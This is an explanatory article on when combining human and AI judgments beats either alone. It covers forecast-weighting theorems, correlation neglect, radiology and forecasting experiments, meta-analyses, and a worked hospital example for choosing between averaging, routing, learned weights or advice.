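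Without any assumptions, no weight guarantees an accurate combined forecast. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proves a similar result for two forecasters of a yes-or-no event. Suppose each sees one of two tossed coins, and the event is that the coins match. Both always say 50%, although together they know the answer. A rule that uses only their forecasts has a mean squared error of at least 0.25, while someone who saw both coins would have an error of 0. In the worst case, therefore, no rule does better than ignoring both forecasters and always saying 50%. Assumptions can make this gap much smaller. For example, if the two forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, a rule cited in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) always has a mean squared error within 0.026 of the ideal.

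Byun and Wilder assume much more, leaving only one number unknown, how well the model's output tracks the truth. The hospital in their setting can see how the doctor's and the model's outputs are correlated. De Oliveira and colleagues' decision-maker, by contrast, knew how accurate each source was but not how the sources were correlated.

### One unknown number

Suppose a doctor and a model assess how far each patient's severity is above or below average. Let t be the true value, h the doctor's estimate and a the model's output, all normally distributed around zero. The doctor's estimate is scaled so that h is the best prediction of t from h alone. The combined prediction, h + b × a, keeps the doctor's estimate at full weight and adds b times the model's output, so b isn't a share between 0 and 1.

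The hospital has long records on its doctors, so it knows how h relates to t. It can also measure c, the covariance between the model's output and the doctor's estimate, without waiting for any outcomes. The unknown is s, the covariance between the model's output and the truth. Squaring the combined error and averaging gives

loss of the combination = human's loss + b² × Var(a) − 2b × (s − c)

The b² term is the error added by the model's variability. The reduction in error depends on s − c, the covariance between the model's output and the doctor's error, t − h.

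If the hospital knew s, it could set b to (s − c) / Var(a) and reduce the loss by (s − c)² / Var(a). Any signal that isn't redundant would then help, as it does in averaging when the errors are known, although the best weight may be negative. For example, if a doctor's estimates have a variance of 1, half of it noise, then the true values have a variance of 2 and the doctor's loss is 1. Suppose the model's output also has a variance of 1 and c is 0.2. If s is 0.3, a weight of 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.99. If s is 0.1, a weight of −0.1 also lowers it to 0.99, but a weight of +0.1 raises it to 1.03.

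If a hospital considers both values of s possible, the only safe weight is zero. The outputs alone barely narrow the range, because any s between about −0.78 and 1.18 fits everything the hospital can measure here.

### What the hospital has to believe

To use the model safely, the hospital needs a floor, the lowest value of s it considers possible. Byun and Wilder state their condition in terms of the *error covariance*, which is how far the doctor's and the model's outputs still move together among patients with the same true severity. Some positive weight on the model is guaranteed to help exactly when

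largest possible error covariance < floor × (doctor's noise variance / doctor's total variance)

The guaranteed reduction in loss is the square of the gap between the two sides, divided by Var(a).

If the floor is 0.3 and half of the doctor's variance is noise, the error covariance has to stay below 0.15. At a covariance of 0.05, the gap is 0.10 and the guaranteed gain is 0.01, on a human loss of 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, the guaranteed gain is 0.15² = 0.0225, and negatively correlated errors raise it further. So if the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any floor above zero is enough, as long as the doctor isn't perfect.

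The condition is easier to meet when the doctor's judgments are noisier. The limit would be 0.27 if noise made up 90% of the doctor's variance, and 0.03 if it made up 10%. So when errors are positively correlated, the case for using the AI depends partly on the human judging poorly, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation.

The hospital can't measure the error covariance without outcomes, but the equations in Byun and Wilder's proof reduce the condition to whether the floor exceeds c, meaning that the model has to track the truth more closely than it tracks the doctor. In the example, 0.3 is greater than 0.2, and the difference is the same 0.10. The hospital needs a belief only about how closely the model tracks the truth.

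This form also shows that negatively correlated errors don't help by themselves. If a model reversed the doctor's estimates, its errors would be perfectly negatively correlated with the doctor's, but s and c would both be −1, and the gain would be zero. Byun and Wilder exclude this case by requiring a floor above zero. They also extend the result on negatively related errors to non-normal distributions, provided the AI's signal rises with the truth at some minimum rate.

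### Why the safe weight is so small

The hospital has to choose b for the least accurate model it considers possible. The table shows the loss for several weights if the model turns out to be more accurate than that, with c still at 0.2.

| Weight on the model (b) | s = 0.3 (the floor) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (doctor alone) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
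| 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Any weight between 0 and 0.2 is safe, and 0.1 gives the largest guaranteed gain. If s is really 0.8, that weight captures less than a third of the possible improvement. The weight of 0.6 that would capture all of it raises the loss by 24% if the model is only as good as the floor. (The hospital can do slightly better by first subtracting the part of the model's output that the doctor's estimate predicts, which raises the guaranteed gain from 0.0100 to 0.0104.)

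A cautious weight loses the most accuracy when the model is good, but then a few outcomes are enough to show that it is good. The estimated difference between s and c reaches twice its standard error after about 15 cases if s is 0.8, and after about 400 if s is 0.3.

### A guarantee against the human only

The cautious rule guarantees only augmentation, because its benchmark is the doctor working alone. The combination can still do worse than the model alone. If s is actually 1.1, for example, the combination with a weight of 0.1 has a loss of 0.83, compared with 1 for the doctor and 0.79 for the model's output when properly scaled and used without the doctor.

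Byun and Wilder call their result complementarity and conclude that the combination improves on either agent alone, but their theorems don't establish this. If the model is less accurate than the doctor, a combination that beats the doctor also beats the model, but the hospital would need to know this about a model whose accuracy is uncertain.

The same benchmark applies to their yes-or-no version, in which a decision-maker invests in a project if the chance that its quality passes a threshold is high enough to justify the cost. The combined rule overrides the human only when the evidence supports doing so for every AI considered possible, so its expected payoff is at least as high as the human's.

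Such a rule rarely overrules a person's decision. If we use the doctor's numbers for the investor, with a threshold at average quality and a cost of 0.3 for a payoff of 1, the rule would cancel fewer than 2% of projects, all of them borderline. It would almost never add one, because that would require an AI signal about five standard deviations above what the investor's estimate predicts. Additions are rarer because a favourable signal raises the expected quality but also reduces the uncertainty, and a project expected to miss the threshold can pass only if its quality is uncertain.

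### How similar human and model errors are

Byun and Wilder measured error correlations on two sets of forecasts. In the first, GPT-5 and expert human forecasters answered 181 questions from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions about future events. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated from data series such as counts of protests. In the second, GPT-5-mini and people forecast the effect sizes of 43 survey experiments from TESS, a US programme that runs such experiments for social scientists.

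The errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on TESS. Byun and Wilder conclude that current models are in the difficult setting, where errors are positively correlated. Both figures should be interpreted with some caution.

The ForecastBench figures look wrong. The human forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.514, although always saying 50% would score 0.25 and Karger and colleagues report 0.096 for their experts' median forecast. Recalibrating the human forecasts lowers the error to 0.154, so they contain plenty of information. This pattern would appear if the yes and no outcomes had been swapped. For forecasters who miss by 0.3 on average, the swap would raise a mean squared error of 0.12 to 0.52. It would also inflate the correlation, because everyone would seem badly wrong on the same questions.

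The true correlation is probably still high. The published figures imply a mean squared disagreement of only about 0.04 between GPT-5 and the people. If both had mean squared errors of about 0.12, their correlation would be roughly 0.84, in line with the 0.81 and 0.92 implied by the earlier comparisons of language models with markets.

A bigger problem is that the correlation between forecast errors differs from the error covariance in the theorem. Suppose the doctor's and the model's estimates are each half noise, and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. Both sets of estimates are cautious, so they are too low for severe cases and too high for mild ones. Their errors, measured as estimate minus truth, then correlate at 0.5. But the error covariance in the theorem is zero, and adding the model with a weight of 0.5 would cut the loss by a quarter.

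When a human and an AI both exaggerate effect sizes, their errors can be correlated even if their noise is independent. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a study of 70 survey experiments, found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts but systematically overestimated effect sizes. An error correlation of 0.216 on TESS could therefore arise with little or no shared noise. Researchers can better judge whether the AI can help by directly comparing its covariance with the truth to its covariance with the human.

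Switching to another model may not add much independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The models may have learned human biases from their training text. Before ChatGPT was released, human biases varied across topics in nearly the same way as the models' (a correlation of 0.87), but that figure is based on five topics, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

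### Asking the model to be different

If a model repeats what people already think, the easiest remedy is to ask it for something else. Byun and Wilder tried several prompts, with these results. The last column shows how much lower the combination's loss was than that of the recalibrated human forecasts.

| What the prompt asked for | Error correlation, ForecastBench | Error correlation, TESS | Reduction in loss, TESS |
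|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 | 2.7% |
| A correction of the likely human error | 0.995 | 0.175 | 0.8% |
| Reasoning unlike the model's own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 | 1.0% |
| Reasoning unlike a human's explanation | 0.985 | not tested | not tested |
| A forecast that ignores the background information | 0.967 | not tested | not tested |
| An unreasonable forecast, opposite to the typical one | 0.498 | −0.338 | 6.5% |

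The prompt that asked for different reasoning, which was the closest of these to asking what other forecasters had overlooked, hardly changed the correlations. The model gave new reasons but made much the same forecasts. The correction prompt raised the correlation on ForecastBench, perhaps because it included a summary of the human forecasts. Tiwari and colleagues likewise found that a model added less to an existing forecast when it had been shown that forecast.

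Only the contrarian prompt had a large effect. On ForecastBench, it lowered GPT-5's own error from 0.451 to 0.216, but the combination's loss only from 0.154 to 0.153. Deliberately unreasonable forecasts shouldn't be more accurate, so this is another sign that the outcomes may have been reversed.

The TESS results are more believable. The contrarian forecasts were the least accurate of the four kinds tested, with a mean squared error of 0.0351, but they improved the combination most. The most accurate forecasts, with an error of 0.0185, came from the prompt that asked for different reasoning, and they improved the combination by only 1%. But with only 43 experiments, the differences between prompts could easily be due to chance.

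Byun and Wilder suggest training models to complement people instead of relying on prompts. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *ComplLLM*. Their language model reads a text, such as a radiology report, alongside an existing recommendation, such as an image model's estimate of heart trouble. Training rewards it for picking out findings that, added to the recommendation, would improve the best possible decision. A finding that predicts heart trouble earns no reward if the recommendation already reflects it. In controlled studies, the findings it picked out improved decisions by both people and language models. But the reward depends on true outcomes, so the model can't be trained this way on tasks without them.

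### Borrowing weights until outcomes arrive

A hospital or laboratory might instead reuse weights from an earlier task. Byun and Wilder tested this by fitting a combination rule to all topics but one and applying it to the remaining topic. For TESS experiments on framing, the borrowed rule did about as well as one fitted to framing experiments, with an error of 0.0123 against 0.0120. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, the borrowed rule's error was about six times as high, at 0.0029 against 0.0005. On ForecastBench questions about prices, the borrowed rule did better, perhaps because it was fitted to more data.

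These tests also refitted the weight on the human forecasts, so the AI may not be the cause of the failures. The failures are still a warning about borrowing a rule. A user could observe changes in how the human and AI forecasts moved together without knowing the outcomes, but those changes didn't reliably show where the borrowed rule would fail.

Once outcomes arrive, the weights can change gradually. Tiwari and colleagues' system returns the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved. After that, it mixes weights fitted to all sources with weights fitted to the individual source. The source's own weights get a share of n / (n + 50), where n is the number of its questions that have resolved. That share is one-sixth for a source with 10 resolved questions and four-fifths for one with 200.

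## When the human does the weighting

Tiwari and colleagues' system calculates its weights from past outcomes, but most deployed systems have no such formula. Instead, a person sees the AI's output and decides how much to rely on it. This is also an adaptive rule, but the designer controls only what the person is shown. The weights depend on what the person believes about the AI and the evidence behind its output.

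### Added information minus misuse

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI advice into two parts. For squared error and a wider family of losses,

reduction in the human's loss = added information − penalty for misuse

Added information is how much the loss would fall if the person used the AI's output perfectly. With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's prediction and the best possible prediction from the same information. Neither can be negative, so advice makes a person less accurate exactly when the penalty is larger than the added information.

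An AI's accuracy on its own is a poor measure of how much information it adds. A model that reads the same X-ray as an expert could be very useful to a novice and useless to the expert. Conversely, a doctor and a model that would not change any treatment decision alone may do so together. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and the doctor and the model each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, independently of each other. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two flags raise it to 83.1%.

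The penalty depends on the kind of error people make. Amin and colleagues study *correlation neglect*, in which people treat two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor who reads a lab result and then sees a model's estimate based partly on that result counts the result twice.

In their model, the evidence about a patient is a large pool of equally informative clues. The doctor and the AI each see some of the clues, and each averages the ones it sees. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so it grows in proportion to the number of clues. The *information overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. The doctor's precision is τ_H, the AI's is τ_A, and the prior precision, τ_0, is 1 divided by the variance of the true value across patients. Their sum is T.

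A doctor who neglects correlation gives each source a weight proportional to its precision:

prediction = (τ_0 × average patient + τ_H × doctor's estimate + τ_A × AI's estimate) / T

These weights would be ideal if the doctor and the AI shared no clues. The actual loss is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the loss when the sources are independent. The second comes from the errors that the doctor and the AI share through their common clues. It is twice the product of the two weights, τ_H/T and τ_A/T, and the covariance between the doctor's errors and the AI's, λ/τ_H. The loss is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) for the doctor alone and 1/(τ_0 + τ_A) for the AI alone.

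### Too weak to help, or too strong to need help

Suppose the prior precision is 1 and the doctor's is 4, so the unaided doctor has a loss of 0.200. The table compares different AIs. The column for ideal use gives the loss of a doctor who correctly allows for the overlap.

| Overlap | AI's precision | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Ideal use of the AI | Best available option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
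| 0.8 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.195 | Doctor alone |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.184 | Doctor with AI |
| 0.25 | 12 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.075 | AI alone |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.059 | AI alone |

Amin and colleagues call the first situation *impairment*, the second complementarity and the last two *automation*. In the first row, the AI adds information worth 0.005, but the doctor loses 0.013 by misusing it. The doctor gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.29, when the overlap justifies only 0.11. In the second row, the AI is as precise as the doctor, so the doctor is right to weight the two estimates equally. The doctor's only remaining mistake is to move a little too far from the average patient.

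When the overlap is one half or less, any AI helps even a doctor who neglects correlation, because it provides at least as many new clues as ones the doctor already has. Above one half, the AI helps this doctor only if its precision exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 3 at an overlap of 0.8. The AI alone becomes more accurate than the assisted doctor at a precision of about 4.4 if the overlap is 0.8, and 10.7 if it is 0.25. If the overlap is above 0.9, no AI produces complementarity with this doctor.

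The overlap can't exceed τ_H/τ_A, because the AI can't share more clues with the doctor than the doctor has. All four rows are within this limit, and the last is exactly at it. In that row, the AI has every clue the doctor has, so even an ideal doctor could only repeat the AI's estimate, and any weight on the doctor's own estimate does harm. The row with a precision of 12 illustrates misuse better, because the doctor still knows something the AI doesn't. Ideal use would beat the AI alone, but double counting loses that advantage.

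Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. Their own account of the clues implies that, in this model, this is true only if the doctor has too little private information. They argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same pool of accessible clues, but then the AI can't become more precise than that whole pool. Suppose half of the doctor's clues come from examining the patient and the AI can never obtain them. At an overlap of 0.25, the accessible pool has a total precision of 8, below the 10.7 at which the AI alone would take over. The assisted doctor would then have a loss of 0.101, compared with 0.111 for the best possible AI.

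### Trust, and decisions with only two answers

The same six researchers later extended the model to yes-or-no decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a person by two numbers. *Awareness* is the share of the true overlap that the person allows for, from 0 for complete neglect to 1 for full understanding. *Trust* multiplies the weight on the AI's evidence, so a person with a trust of 0.5 gives the AI half the weight that their own beliefs would justify.

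Complementarity is now possible at any overlap below 1, even with complete neglect. When yes and no are equally likely beforehand, accuracy depends only on which side of 50% the final probability falls, so overconfidence does not reduce it, and a person who gives equal weight to an equally capable AI is using it as well as possible. The gain can be tiny, though. If the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time and the overlap is 0.9, together they are right 80.6% of the time. The range of suitable AIs is also narrow at that overlap, because the AI's capability (which plays the role of precision here) has to be between 80% and 107% of the person's.

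Too little trust can compensate for correlation neglect. At an overlap of 0.9, a person with a trust of 0.5 starts to benefit from an AI once it has 60% of the person's capability, compared with 80% for a person with a trust of 1. Teaching people to trust an AI fully can therefore make them less accurate if the AI is weak and mostly repeats what they know. With strong AIs, low trust is a disadvantage. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone becomes more accurate than the pair at 1.41 times the person's capability if trust is 0.5, and at 1.62 times if trust is 1.

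Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, a data set in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI's response. They used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the AI's response. Workers with OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.1%, significantly below the 88.4% of GPT-4o alone. Workers with Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model from Meta, scored 79.5%, and the model alone scored 78.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

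The estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. Part of this shortfall may reflect limited information rather than distrust. Workers saw only one response and had to guess how reliable it was, whereas Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got each question right over as many as 50 attempts. The data rule out complete correlation neglect but provide little evidence of how much harm such neglect does, because the estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama.

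A simulated rule that gave better weights to the same two signals sided with GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, while the workers did so in 70%. The rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to just below that of GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

### Radiologists with a chest X-ray model

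Professionals who share evidence with an AI provide a more direct test of correlation neglect. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess past patients from Stanford's hospital. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results, none of which the AI used. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model trained on about 224,000 X-rays.

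For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several findings and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, one in the lungs and one around the heart. Most such findings have no definitive test, so the study used the judgments of five experienced chest specialists at another hospital as the standard. A finding counted as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with these specialists, although the main results held under several other definitions.

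The experiment used three designs because each has a weakness. In the largest, 159 radiologists assessed 60 patients each and never saw the same patient twice. This avoids memory effects but doesn't show how a radiologist's view of a given patient changes. In another, 33 radiologists assessed every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. The remaining 35 assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it.

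The AI alone had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. AUROC here is the chance that a patient with the finding is given a higher probability than a patient without it. Statistically combining the AI's probabilities with the radiologists' unaided ones raised this to 0.88.

Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. It didn't significantly reduce their average error, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced it by 4%. Gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's output helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed the performance of those who had been highly confident that a finding was absent.

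To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their estimates, in log-odds:

log-odds with the AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

An ideal radiologist would give both terms a weight of 1, with the second term counting only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. So the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the ideal weight. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because someone who only underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. In the version of the model that fits best by a wide margin, radiologists also treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both come from the same X-ray.

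This kind of neglect can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a finding. A radiologist looks at a suspicious X-ray and estimates 60%, and the AI gives 40%. If the AI usually gives a higher figure when an X-ray looks this suspicious and the finding is real, then 40% is evidence against the finding, and the radiologist's estimate should fall. A radiologist who neglects the shared image notices only that 40% is above the usual 20%, and takes it as further evidence of the finding. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises from 60% to 65%. In the data, AI probabilities between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' average estimates, when ideal use would have lowered them.

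These radiologists had both of the faults in Kong and colleagues' model. They ignored the overlap between their information and the AI's, and they gave the AI too little weight. Correcting only the weight might not help them, because a radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still ignored the shared image would go further in the wrong direction on such cases.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist using the AI, given the AI's probability and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases were best left to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist who saw the AI's output. Many more would have gone to radiologists using the AI if radiologists had combined the information correctly. This result describes the average radiologist, but individuals varied, and about 48% did improve with the AI.

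### The record across 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI achieved augmentation, scoring 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large gain. They did not achieve complementarity on average, because they scored 0.23 lower than the better of the human or the AI alone (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

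| Experiments | Difference from the better party |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than human alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |

Whether the combination beat both depended most on whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a study that used the same design for several tasks. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

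Those numbers also support a simpler explanation, which is that the combination failed on the hotel reviews because people started too far behind the AI. The AI raised their accuracy by 14 points there, compared with only 9 on the birds, but 14 points weren't enough to catch up. Across the collection, the combination's gain over people alone was also larger when the AI was the stronger party. The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed fit this explanation too.

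The positive result for creating content comes from only 34 effects and could be due to chance, although its difference from the result for fixed choices probably isn't. Neither showing people the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference on average, though the field has devoted much of its effort to both.

The average is a poor guide to any particular system, because about 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better party reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, and most of it remains unexplained. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in that comparison, but they did in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. The experiments also predate most current AI systems. Stronger AIs would tend to raise people's scores further but make complementarity harder to reach.

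### Can people learn to use the AI?

A person who never finds out which answers were right has little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers.

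Their reanalysis, first posted in December 2025, compares the results with and without such feedback, again measured against the better party:

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| With explanations of the AI's output | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Across all conditions, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. It is stronger where people also saw explanations, with an estimated difference of 0.60 (95% interval 0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference where people saw no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. That would explain why explanations had no effect on average in the original analysis, since most results with explanations came from conditions without feedback.

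The comparison is between different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. The figure of +0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. Studies that give feedback may also differ in other ways, such as using easier tasks. In three studies with data on every case, people learned over time to side with a better AI, but only when something they could observe indicated when it was right, because feedback can't teach a pattern people can't see. Many real jobs also provide little feedback or provide it late. For example, a radiologist may never learn what happened to a patient.

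### Two settings where people beat both

People managing a shop's stock do see the results of their decisions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants decided how much of a product to order in each period, based on real sales data. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs. The score was profit as a share of a theoretical maximum.

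| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw the model's recommendation scored about 10% higher than the person without the model or the model without the person, whichever was better. Baek and colleagues use a person with the formula as the human baseline because companies already work this way. The result therefore shows what the language model adds when people already have the formula, and doesn't include a comparison with people working unaided. In the last row, people who could only give occasional guidance added nothing to the model's own score, which shows that the form of the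 human's involvement matters.

The participants' changes to the model's orders suggest where the gain came from. In one of the three games, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The model sometimes followed the formula, while people noticed the missing deliveries and ordered more. In another game, people ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended during the summer and more as autumn approached. The model often took the same clues into account, but people and the model helped each other because they didn't always miss the same ones.

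People's average score with AI help can beat both their average score alone and the AI's score, even if no individual beats the better of their own score and the AI's. Suppose one person scores 0.3 alone, another scores 0.7, and the AI scores 0.5. If the weaker person copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, their average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the weaker person only matches the AI and the stronger one still scores 0.7.

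Baek and colleagues therefore estimated the smallest share of people who must have scored higher with the model than either they or the model would have scored alone. They compared the distribution of scores in the group with the model to a distribution of baseline scores, each the higher of a person's score without the model and the model's own score. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is a lower bound on that share. The bound was 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games.

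The two smaller figures are weaker evidence than they look. With only about 20 people in each group and few tied scores, the largest gap would average nearly 20% even if the distributions were identical, and it would exceed 37% about one time in 20. The average individual gain was clearly positive only in the game with the 60% bound. The evidence that the group as a whole improved is much stronger, at least for these three games and these students.

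The other positive result concerns the AI's confidence. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 people to watch moving dots for three seconds and say which of four colours was most common. In each of 100 rounds, participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct one. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its accuracy independently of how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which they measured by AUROC, as the routing studies did.

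| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

At the same AI accuracy, better separation raised the final accuracy by 11 points. The less accurate AI in the last row, which was no more accurate than the people it advised, helped them significantly more than the more accurate AIs with an AUROC of 0.89 or less. Li and Steyvers derive this possibility from a model in which an ideal user follows the AI whenever its confidence is above a threshold. With perfect separation, someone who is right 53% of the time could accept the AI's answer in the 66% of rounds where it is right and answer about half of the others correctly on their own, for a total accuracy of about 84%. The participants reached 78%, so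 they used the signal well but not perfectly.

This advantage disappears if the person is only guessing. It is then best always to follow the AI, so only its accuracy matters. A signal also has to be very good to make a large difference. An AUROC of 0.76 took people only 3 points above the AI's own accuracy, and Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 in Shi and colleagues' routing test. This may partly explain why showing people an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis.

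## Choosing a rule for a system with a human in the loop

Suppose an emergency department buys a model that detects wrist fractures on X-rays. The doctors can also press on the wrist and ask how the injury happened, so a doctor and the model together might be more accurate than either alone. The department could leave the decision to the doctor or to the model, average their probabilities, weight those probabilities using past cases, route each patient to one of them, or show the doctor the model's output. It can narrow these options with a few measurements.

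### Collecting the records

For several months, the doctors record a yes or no and a probability for each patient before they see the model's output. They answer first because nobody can reconstruct afterwards what a doctor would have thought without the model. All the accuracies, correlations and shares below depend on that first answer.

The department also needs the true outcome for every patient, or for a random sample. If only patients who return in pain get a second scan, the records will omit some fractures that both the doctor and the model missed, and both will look more accurate than they are.

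It should also write down in advance where it expects each party to be better, as Rastogi and colleagues recommend. Here the department suspects that old fractures and metal plates confuse the model, so it records which wrists have them. After 2,000 patients, it has these counts:

| | Ordinary wrists | Old fracture or plate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,400 | 180 | 1,580 |
| Only the model right | 150 | 20 | 170 |
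| Only the doctor right | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Total | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |

The doctors are right for 85% of patients and the model for 87.5%. For 6% of patients, the doctor is right and the model is wrong, so any rule that picks one of the two answers can be right for at most 93.5%. If that 6% had been 0.5%, the department could have used the model alone.

Suppose the doctors' probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.12, the model's have an error of 0.09, and the two sets of errors correlate at 0.6. That correlation is below 0.87, the limit for averaging in this case. A weight of 0.32 on the doctor gives the lowest error, 0.081, compared with 0.084 for equal weights.

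### Comparing the options

The department fits each rule on half of the records, tests it on the other half, and then swaps the halves. It counts a missed fracture and a needless plaster cast as equally bad, which a real hospital might not.

| Rule | Patients judged correctly (of 2,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 1,700 | 85.0% |
| Doctor who sees the model's output (estimate) | 1,734 | 86.7% |
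| Model alone | 1,750 | 87.5% |
| Fixed average of the probabilities | 1,766 | 88.3% |
| Old fractures and plates to the doctor, the rest to the model | 1,790 | 89.5% |
| Learned weights | 1,800 | 90.0% |

The records can't show how well advice would work, because the doctors answered without it. The estimate instead uses rates from the comparison by Berger and colleagues, in which people who disagreed with the AI's advice settled on the correct answer 34% of the time when the AI was right and 80% of the time when they were right themselves. If the department's doctors did the same, they would do better with advice than without it, but not better than the model alone. The department would have to run a trial to find out whether they do.

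Routing is the better choice here, even though learned weights are slightly more accurate. The two rules give different answers for 60 patients, and learned weights are correct for 35 of them and routing for 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Routing needs a doctor's answer for only 300 of the 2,000 patients, while learned weights need one for all of them.

With other measurements, the department should choose differently:

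| Rule | Measurements that favour it |
|---|---|
| AI alone | The human is rarely right when the AI is wrong, or nothing on record predicts when |
| Human alone | The human is at least as good on every case type |
| Fixed average | The outputs are numbers or probabilities, the error correlation is below the limit, and there are few past cases |
| Learned weights | The human judges every case anyway, and there are at least several hundred joint records |
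| Routing | Something known beforehand separates the cases where the human is better, and human time is expensive |
| Advice | A trial shows that people accept good corrections and reject bad ones often enough to beat the AI |

A router also has to avoid overloading the people it sends cases to. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns from results how many patients to leave to a person. Results improved as that number rose to 18 and then declined, possibly because people could not handle more.

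### How many cases a verdict takes

To compare a new rule with the better party, the department applies both to the same patients. Patients on whom both are right or both are wrong don't affect the comparison. Let s be the share of patients on whom exactly one of the two is right, and g the gain in accuracy. The number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, at the usual 5% significance level, is

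n = [1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − g²)]² / g²

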